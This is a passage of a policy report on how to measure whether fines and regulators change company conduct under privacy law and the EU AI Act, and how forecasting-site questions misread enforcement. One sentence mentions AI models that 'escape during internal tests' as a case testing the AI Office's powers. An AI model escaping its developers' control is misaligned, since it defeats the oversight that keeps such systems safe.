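But several things happened at about the same time. In 2021 noyb began a campaign of complaints against sites using a popular brand of banner, and 42% of those sites fixed their problems within months. In April 2022 Google announced a new banner, which other companies could copy. Reject buttons also became more common across Europe that year. French sites seem to have changed faster than the rest, but the study did not formally compare them with similar sites elsewhere over the same months.

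Across countries, compliance correlated more strongly with whether an authority had published guidance (0.62) than with the number of cookie cases it had brought (0.42). Slovakia had no recorded cases or guidance, yet 43% of its banners had a reject button by 2024, about the same as France's 42%. Denmark had the highest share, 61%, and no recorded fines. Countries that care about privacy may have both more active authorities and more careful websites, so neither correlation shows what caused compliance.

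The French evidence and the correlations could still both be right, because guidance explains what a website should do and a fine gives it a reason to do it. The fines on Google and Facebook came after the guidance, so we can't tell whether they would have worked without it.

The archives also missed roughly half of all banners. The researchers counted a reject button anywhere in the banner, even if visitors had to click through to a second page, which is a looser standard than the one the fines were based on. One author works at the CNIL, though this doesn't mean the results are wrong.

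*(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023) has a better comparison group. Until 2015, the UK's privacy regulator had to prove substantial damage or distress before imposing certain fines. In 2018, a new law raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The paper uses more than 5,000 of the regulator's past actions to identify industries with high and low exposure to enforcement, then compares job advertisements from both groups within the same local labour markets.

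After the first change, the share of advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26% in highly exposed industries relative to the others. After the second, the difference reached 52%. The 2015 reform made fines easier to impose without giving firms a new set of privacy duties, so it is especially useful for separating the effect of enforcement from that of the law's content.

The comparison could still be misleading if criminals were increasingly attacking the industries that held the most personal data. Those industries are also the most exposed to enforcement, and they would have hired more security staff whatever the regulator did. The regulator's records ran until 2018, so the measure of exposure partly reflects what the regulator did after the first reform. An advertisement for a security expert isn't proof of compliance, since the firm may not fill the post or may break the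 law anyway.

### Testing AI rules

The AI Act's staggered start dates will allow comparisons of this kind. Its main duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems eight months before they apply to high-risk systems built into regulated products. If only the stand-alone systems improve during those eight months, commercial pressure on the whole industry is a less likely explanation. Some companies make both kinds and may prepare them together, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

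That comparison would measure the effect of a duty, not of enforcing it. To measure the effect of enforcement, researchers need differences in authorities' powers or actions. They could compare countries whose AI regulators start work at different times, as Christensen and colleagues did with securities rules. They could also study model makers, whose duties began a year before the Commission could fine them. A change in conduct when the power to fine began would be better evidence of an enforcement effect than a change when the duties began, although other events in August 2026 could also explain it.

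Another method is to compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold. Under California's $500 million revenue threshold, a developer with $510 million is probably similar to one with $490 million except that the law treats them differently. A gap in safety practices between the two groups would be good evidence of the law's effect if there were hundreds of companies near the threshold, but there are far too few, and the law's computing threshold narrows the group further. A company could also stay just below a threshold to avoid the duties. That would show that the law had changed its behaviour, but the companies on either side would no longer be comparable.

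Researchers can also compare the same product in different places. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compared websites before and after the GDPR, using American visitors to non-EU publishers as the baseline. European visitors to EU publishers encountered about 2.9 fewer trackers than they otherwise would have, and European visitors to non-EU publishers encountered about 1.9 fewer. American visitors to EU publishers saw no significant change. For AI, a researcher could open accounts in several countries and ask Tarn's chatbot the same dosage questions on the same day.

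Comparing places where an order applies with places where it doesn't fails if the company changes its product everywhere. Suppose an EU order leads Tarn to improve its chatbot, and dangerous answers fall from 20 in every hundred to 8 in the EU. Tarn also makes part of the improvement elsewhere, and dangerous answers there fall from 20 to 12. The comparison would show a reduction of only 4 per hundred, although the order led to a reduction of 12 in the EU and 8 elsewhere. If Tarn released the same version worldwide, the order would appear to have had no effect.

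Such spillovers are common enough to matter. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. Both the sites that the law covered and those it did not substantially reduced their contact with outside technology providers. In AI, Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 likewise went further than the government's order.

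Compliance can also appear to improve because companies withdraw from a market. If ten chatbots are on sale and three fail a safety test, the compliance rate is 70%. If the makers of those three leave the country, it rises to 100% without any chatbot becoming safer. Users there may still be better off, but anyone relying on the rate would wrongly conclude that companies had improved their products. Researchers should follow all the original products, including those that disappear. Withdrawals are a realistic concern because, in the British study, the rate at which firms closed rose by up to 13% after the reforms in the industries most exposed to enforcement.

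A regulator can run a randomized experiment when a rule covers thousands of firms. New York City could choose 2,000 employers at random and send a random half of them a letter saying it will check their hiring software. If 9% of the employers that got the letter later published a bias audit, compared with 5% of the others, the difference would be too large to blame on chance. The city would not need to know how many employers the law covers, because random assignment would put similar numbers of covered employers in both groups. The result could understate the letter's effect if some employers responded by dropping the software, since they would have no audit to publish.

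There are too few frontier developers for an experiment to show that enforcement caused a change. Suppose a regulator fines one of six, and that company then improves its testing more than the other five. Even if the fine did nothing and each company was equally likely to improve most, there was a one in six chance of this result. Researchers usually want that chance to be at most one in twenty. General deterrence is even harder to test, because all six companies learn of the fine on the same day and no company is left for comparison. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compared European and other users of 1,104 websites, but similarly could not isolate the effect of the CNIL's €50 million fine on Google in January 2019, a single, widely reported event.

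For these companies, the details of each case may be more informative than statistics. The notices and age question that Italy demanded for ChatGPT appeared within weeks, which is hard to explain by a general trend towards safer products. Dated internal records could settle some cases. For example, they could show that Tarn's rivals approved their testing budgets two months before Tarn was fined, which would rule out the fine as the reason.

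## How misleading measures distort forecasts

Companies and governments can't wait years for internal records before planning, so they rely on forecasts of what regulators will do. Some of these forecasts come from websites where people assign probabilities to future events. Metaculus scores its users on the accuracy of their probabilities. Traders bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket, and the market price serves as a probability.

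A question on one of these sites needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine its answer. They normally name an event, a deadline and a source. Once the outcome is known, someone checks it against the criteria and declares the answer.

The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecaster who gave 63% to something that happened scores (1 − 0.63)², or about 0.14, where zero is perfect. The score depends only on the question's literal criteria, so if the question is whether a regulator will send a letter, a forecaster gets no credit for also foreseeing that companies would ignore it.

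Forecasting questions with vague criteria lead to expensive disputes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of 2025. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether that made it "live", and the dispute went to a vote. "Complied with the AI Act" would be much harder to judge than "live", so people who write questions about enforcement have good reason to ask about a signature, a press release or a fine instead.

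### What existing questions measure

Several forecasting questions cover only whether a law passes. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, which showed a 27% chance, requires a bill with certain provisions to be "signed into federal law". Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed a 32% chance of a law restricting products that use large language models. Both could resolve to "yes" even if the law is never enforced.

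Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) covered a step that also comes before enforcement. Forecasters gave a 35% chance that the Commission would designate a model as having "systemic risk" by the end of 2025. Designation places stricter duties on the model's maker but doesn't mean anyone has checked whether the maker obeys them.

Other questions measure announced penalties. *Will the EU impose a Digital Markets Act fine during Q4 2025?*, by the Metaculus user skmmcj (2025), concerns the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025) put a 15.5% chance on a court ordering at least $100 million over the data used to train a large AI model. That question includes payments to private claimants, so it could resolve "yes" without involving an authority.

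The question closest to this report's subject is Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, about whether European authorities would act against a frontier lab in 2026. A fine, a formal investigation, a binding order or a formal request for information would count, and under the terms "the ultimate success or conclusion of the action is irrelevant". A request for information is the easiest of these steps to take, so in practice the question measures whether the authority has begun monitoring conduct.

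Traders at one point gave this a 63% chance. On a plain reading of the question, the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are enough for a "yes". The forecast was reasonable, but anyone who read it as a 63% chance that the EU would restrain a frontier lab would have been badly wrong.

Even this generous criterion was hard to apply for several weeks. In August, Henna Virkkunen confirmed that some makers of the most advanced models had received requests, but she didn't name them. In mid-September, as Cornelißen noted, the Commission still had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them. A judge could have answered "yes" in August or waited for a name, depending on how strictly they read the criterion.

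Manifold's *Will a G7 data authority fine a major AI agent provider* shows how a question can also leave out the most likely case. It covers fines above $100 million for privacy violations by AI agents, imposed by an authority in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK or the US, and showed a 26% chance. This excludes Ireland, which handles many of the EU's largest privacy cases against American technology companies. If Ireland fined OpenAI €500 million over its agents, the answer would still be "no".

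The question's background text, which an AI wrote, makes the same mistake. It cites fines of €746 million on Amazon and €1.2 billion on Meta as precedents, but Luxembourg and Ireland issued them, and neither country is in the G7. It also attributes roughly €100 million in fines on Clearview AI to G7 authorities, when about half of that came from Greece and the Netherlands. A forecaster who used these examples as a base rate would overestimate the chance of "yes". A fine would count even if it were later appealed or never paid, because the terms require only that an authority "issues" it.

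### From 70% to 18%

Suppose forecasters give a 70% chance that the Commission will open a formal investigation of a particular model maker. The table follows that case to the end, using only illustrative numbers.

| Step | Chance if the previous step happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission opens a formal investigation | 70% | 70% |
| It finds a breach and orders a fine | 70% | 49% |
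| The fine survives appeal | 80% | 39% |
| The company pays | 90% | 35% |
| The company changes the conduct that led to the fine | 50% | 18% |

No step in the table is unlikely, yet the chance of completing all five is only 18%. Each percentage in the middle column has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. An authority that fines companies only when its evidence is overwhelming will order fewer fines, but a larger share of them will survive appeal. A forecaster who took the rate of fines from one authority and the rate of survival on appeal from another could get the combined probability badly wrong.

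The 18% is the chance that the company changes after losing its appeal and paying a fine. The chance that it changes at all is higher, because a case can also succeed without a fine. Brandstätter and Newman (2025) reported in *X fined €120m for breach of EU's Digital Services Act* that on the day the Commission fined X, it also secured legally binding commitments from TikTok to make its advertising more transparent. Christoph explains that the AI Act has a similar procedure, in which a model maker offers commitments on a systemic risk and the Commission makes them binding and closes the matter. In a question about the first fine, that result would count the same as no action.

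The next table adds these other routes, again with illustrative numbers.

| How the case ends | Chance | Chance that conduct changes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine upheld and paid | 35.3% | 50% | 17.6% |
| Fine ordered, then cancelled or not paid | 13.7% | 30% | 4.1% |
| Investigation without a fine | 21% | 50% | 10.5% |
| No formal investigation | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 38% |

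The same 70% forecast is therefore compatible with an 18% chance of change through a paid fine and a 38% chance of change by any route. The company might have made some of those changes without pressure from any authority, so 38% still overstates what enforcement would achieve.

### How long a first fine takes

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often or how quickly something happened in similar cases. The GDPR and the Digital Services Act are the obvious comparisons for the AI Act. The table shows the time between the start of each law's duties and fining powers and an authority's first major fine. It also shows when the AI Act's first major fine would come if it took equally long, counting from August 2026.

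| Authority and company | Powers began | First major fine | Interval | Same interval for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Google, GDPR | May 2018 | €50 million, January 2019 | 8 months | April 2027 |
| European Commission and X, Digital Services Act | August 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | 27 months | November 2028 |
| Ireland and WhatsApp, GDPR | May 2018 | €225 million, September 2021 | 39 months | November 2029 |

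These intervals depend on the starting date. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025) notes that the Commission designated X as a very large platform in April 2023. Counting from that date would add four months. A forecaster who counted from the start of model makers' duties under the AI Act, instead of the start of the power to fine them, would expect the first fine a year too early.

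Another way to estimate the date of a fine is to count from the opening of the case. The Commission took about two years to fine X. According to The Paypers, it opened its case against the shopping platform Temu on 31 October 2024, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined the company €200 million in May 2026, 19 months after opening the case. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would issue a fine between August 2028 and January 2029. That range includes the table's estimate of November 2028, but both rely on the same few Digital Services Act cases, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

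The Digital Services Act is the better comparison for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models because the Commission enforces both itself. France's quick fine on Google under the GDPR is a poor guide because France could act alone only while Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data. Later cases against large technology companies mostly went through Ireland. The GDPR may be a more useful comparison for the AI Act's high-risk rules. Marcelin (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, describes enforcement of the AI Act as shared between member states and the Commission, so delays between national authorities could recur for the high-risk rules.

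The AI Office will probably be slower than the Digital Services Act team, because it has fewer staff and its first major cases may depend on whether the AI Act covers models that escape during internal tests. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend over such incidents.

But the first fine could also come much sooner, for a simpler offence. The Commission can fine a model maker for refusing a request for information or answering it misleadingly, and the maximum fine is the same as for other breaches. Ignoring a request is much easier to prove than a failure to control a dangerous model. A forecasting question about "the first AI Act fine" could therefore resolve "yes" in 2027 because a small developer ignored a request for information.

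The published intervals also leave out cases that are still open. Suppose an authority opens ten cases on the same day. Two end in fines after 20 months and one after 28, and the other seven are still open after 30. The average time to a fine for the three fined cases is just under 23 months, but only three cases in ten produced a fine within 30 months. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* describes unfinished cases under the Digital Services Act, including a preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 over its addictive design, which the company promised to fight, and a new investigation of Meta that April.

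### Mistaking announcements for constraints

A forecaster who skips the steps between a law and its effects may assume that companies change what they do as soon as a government announces the law. An extreme example is a post on DEV Community, a website for programmers, which claimed that the AI Act would force the largest AI companies to rework their compliance. It linked the Act's progress into its final phase to a "potential $10 billion repricing" and a 5% shift in market share. The post stressed penalties of up to 7% of turnover, but that limit applies to banned practices, and model makers face at most 3%. Even the correct maximum is a poor guide to what a company expects to pay.

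This error can distort forecasts of AI development. Suppose full compliance with a new rule would delay a developer's next model by twelve months. Someone who treats the announcement as a constraint adds twelve months to the forecast. If there is a 38% chance that the developer changes its conduct, as in the example above, the average delay is 4.6 months. Perhaps only a quarter of such changes would affect how the developer trains models, and the rest would affect what it releases in Europe. The average delay to training would then be about one month, and there would most likely be no delay.

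The EU's AI Act exempts research, so it could greatly affect the products Europeans use while barely slowing the research behind them. Forecasters who predict that "regulation will slow AI" need to specify whether they mean training, release or use, and in which countries.

Exaggerated reports also distort forecasts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model* described discussions in which the Commission sought information from Anthropic about the model's risks. The Commission had no formal powers over model makers at the time. A formal investigation counts as a "yes" on Manifold's question, so anyone who settled it from the headline would have done so months too early.

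### Mistaking silence for failure

The opposite error is to conclude that a regulator is inactive because it has made no announcements. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks the AI Office is equally likely to be passive or determined to fine serious breaches. A determined office might have a 98% chance of imposing no fine in its first four months, because cases take so long, and a passive office would have a 100% chance. Four months without a fine should therefore lower the forecaster's probability that the office is determined only from 50% to 49.5%.

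The absence of fines becomes more informative with time. If a determined office had only a 25% chance of going 40 months without a fine, the same forecaster should by then have lowered the probability that the office is determined to 20%. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why a forecaster needs to estimate lead times before drawing any conclusion from the absence of fines.

Informal action can also have results that don't appear in a list of fines. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reported that before the AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, it read documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient. By 10 September, according to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The Commission had announced no order requiring that access. It isn't clear how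 much pressure was involved, but a forecaster looking only for formal actions would have missed a significant increase in what European authorities could learn about these models.

An authority may also act under another law. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok AI tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Questions limited to the AI Act would not cover this investigation or the American government's order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

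Someone who mistakes a lack of public enforcement for failure will tend to forecast that regulation has no effect on AI at all. That forecast may be nearly right about the speed of research but wrong about security, outside testing or the features a company offers in Europe. Regulators can discuss those subjects with companies in private, so regulation may change a product long before its effects appear in a legal decision.

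### Fines that nobody imposed

False reports also distort forecasts. In June 2026, Daily AI Shots' *EU AI Act Delivers First Enforcement Actions* reported that the AI Office had fined three companies a combined €47 million for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. It did not name the companies, which supposedly ran a hiring platform, a credit-scoring tool and a system for monitoring public spaces. It credited the magazine Wired but gave no article title, author or date.

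The fines almost certainly never happened, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and the AI Office had no power to fine anyone. When the Commission sent its first requests for information in August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that it was using its new powers under the Act for the first time.

Praesum.ai, a company that offers AI advice to boards, published a similar report, *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (2026), in February. It described fines totalling €18.4 million on a German insurer, a Dutch recruitment software company and a Belgian public body, again without naming them. It dated the decisions to 14 February 2026, which was a Saturday. The Act's start dates rule out both reports, which also contradict each other because each claimed to describe the first enforcement decisions under the Act. Someone who collected AI fines by searching the web could still count both and record €65.4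 million in penalties when the real total was zero.

Bayes' rule shows how far a report like this should change a forecast. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the event happened ÷ chance of the report if it didn't)

Suppose a forecaster who hasn't checked the rules' start dates gives a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the EU has fined companies over high-risk systems. The forecaster then reads on an unreliable website that it has. The site might publish such a story 60% of the time if the fines were real and 20% of the time if they weren't. Since 60 divided by 20 is 3, the story triples the odds to 3 to 99, which raises the probability to about 3%.

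A published Commission decision would be much stronger evidence. If there were a 95% chance of finding one when the fines were real and a 0.1% chance of finding a convincing fake when they weren't, the same forecaster should raise the probability that the fines were real from 1% to about 91%.

The lack of an official announcement is also evidence against the fines. If there is only a 1% chance that the Commission would not announce real fines of €47 million, finding no announcement divides the odds that they are real by 100, and the probability falls from 3% to about 0.03%. It should be even lower for anyone who knows that the duties were not in force.

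Copies of a report are not independent evidence. If a forecaster starts at 1% and triples the odds for each of ten websites that repeat the same story, the probability rises to 99.8%. If nine of those websites took the story from the first without checking it, they add almost no evidence, and the probability should be about 3%.

Sources can also disagree about when a real event happened. Mätzler dates the first AI Act requests to 24 August 2026, but *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says the Commission sent them on 1 September. The later date can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing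 on 1 September, so Mills probably mistook the date of the confirmation for the date of the letters.

A week's difference in the reported date would reverse the answer to a question with a deadline of 31 August. The wording of reports can matter as much as their dates. Euronews summarised its October story by saying the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. In December the Commission said it had only sent requests for information. Both descriptions are defensible in ordinary English, but they lead to different answers if a question requires a formal investigation.

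### A better set of questions

Covering the whole chain takes a set of questions. The set below covers the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A site would publish the questions together so that forecasters could see how the probability falls from one to the next.

| Question | What settles it | Deadline | Treatment of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the Commission open proceedings that may lead to a fine? | The Commission's announcement | End of 2027 | Ignored |
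| Will it make a model maker's commitments legally binding? | The published decision | End of 2029 | Ignored |
| Will it fine a model maker for something other than its response to a request for information or access? | The published decision | End of 2029 | Ignored |
| Will at least half of the first such fine survive? | The final judgment, or the end of the time allowed for appeal | End of 2034 | "Still pending" is a separate answer |
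| Will the company have paid everything due? | Written confirmation from the Commission | One year after the fine becomes final | A bank guarantee does not count as payment |
| Will the company have corrected the breach? | A check by an auditor named in advance, on the version then on sale | One year after the decision | Answered even if a court suspends or cancels the fine |
| Will at least 80% of the model makers on a list fixed today have published a complete summary of their training data? | Two reviewers using a published checklist | End of 2028 | Not relevant |

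If the Commission never imposes a fine, the site cancels the questions about survival, payment and correction and scores nobody on them. The last question puts companies that leave the European market in a separate group, so departures can't raise the compliance rate.

The first question avoids the phrase "formal investigation" because the Commission may investigate and request measures before it opens proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the official text of the regulation on EUR-Lex. An investigation could therefore be well advanced while the answer to the first question was still "no". Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation, which has governed the Commission's procedure since 10 August 2026 and covers the opening and closing of such proceedings, companies' replies to preliminary findings, and time limits. The criteria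 should cite the regulation and explain that an investigation can begin before proceedings open.

The whole set also needs a rule for conflicting reports. An official document should override news coverage, and the date on the document should override the date of any announcement. A news report alone should not be enough for a "yes". This rule would delay some correct answers, but it would prevent questions from being settled on the basis of the invented €47 million figure.

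The Digital Services Act offers a useful model for the question about correcting the breach. After its fine, X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about its misleading blue checkmarks and 90 to deal with its failings on advertising records and researchers' access to data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X also appealed against the fine, as Slaughter and May notes. Questions about conduct and questions about the fine need separate dates, because waiting for the appeal would delay by years any answer on whether X met those deadlines.

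The steps after a fine can also be slow. The Commission fined the shopping platform AliExpress €550 million in July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the company had until 20 October to submit a plan for correcting its breaches. An advisory board then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide on the plan and set a period for carrying it out. If everyone used all the time allowed, the Commission would set that period in late December, five months after the fine. A one-year deadline for correction is therefore short, and a second check after two years would be worth paying for.

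The main drawback of these questions is that they take years to resolve. Forecasters learn from their scores, and someone who answers the question about appeals today may get no score until 2034. By then, AI companies may have replaced their models many times, and the law may have changed. On a real-money market, traders would have to tie up their stakes for years, so fewer would take part and the price would be less informative.

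Conditional questions also waste effort. Under the illustrative chances used earlier, there is a 51% chance that the Commission never orders a fine, which would leave every forecast about appeal, payment and correction unscored. The checks also cost money, because someone has to pay an auditor and reviewers. Two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a summary is complete, but they would rarely disagree about whether the Commission had announced a fine.

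Forecasting sites should therefore keep the questions that resolve quickly, but present them as forecasts of early events, such as the opening of proceedings. A forecast that gives a 70% chance of proceedings by the end of 2027 is useful to a company deciding whether to hire lawyers. The question about whether the breach is corrected takes years longer to resolve and requires paying an auditor, but it is worth asking for a government deciding whether it can rely on the AI Act to make models safer.
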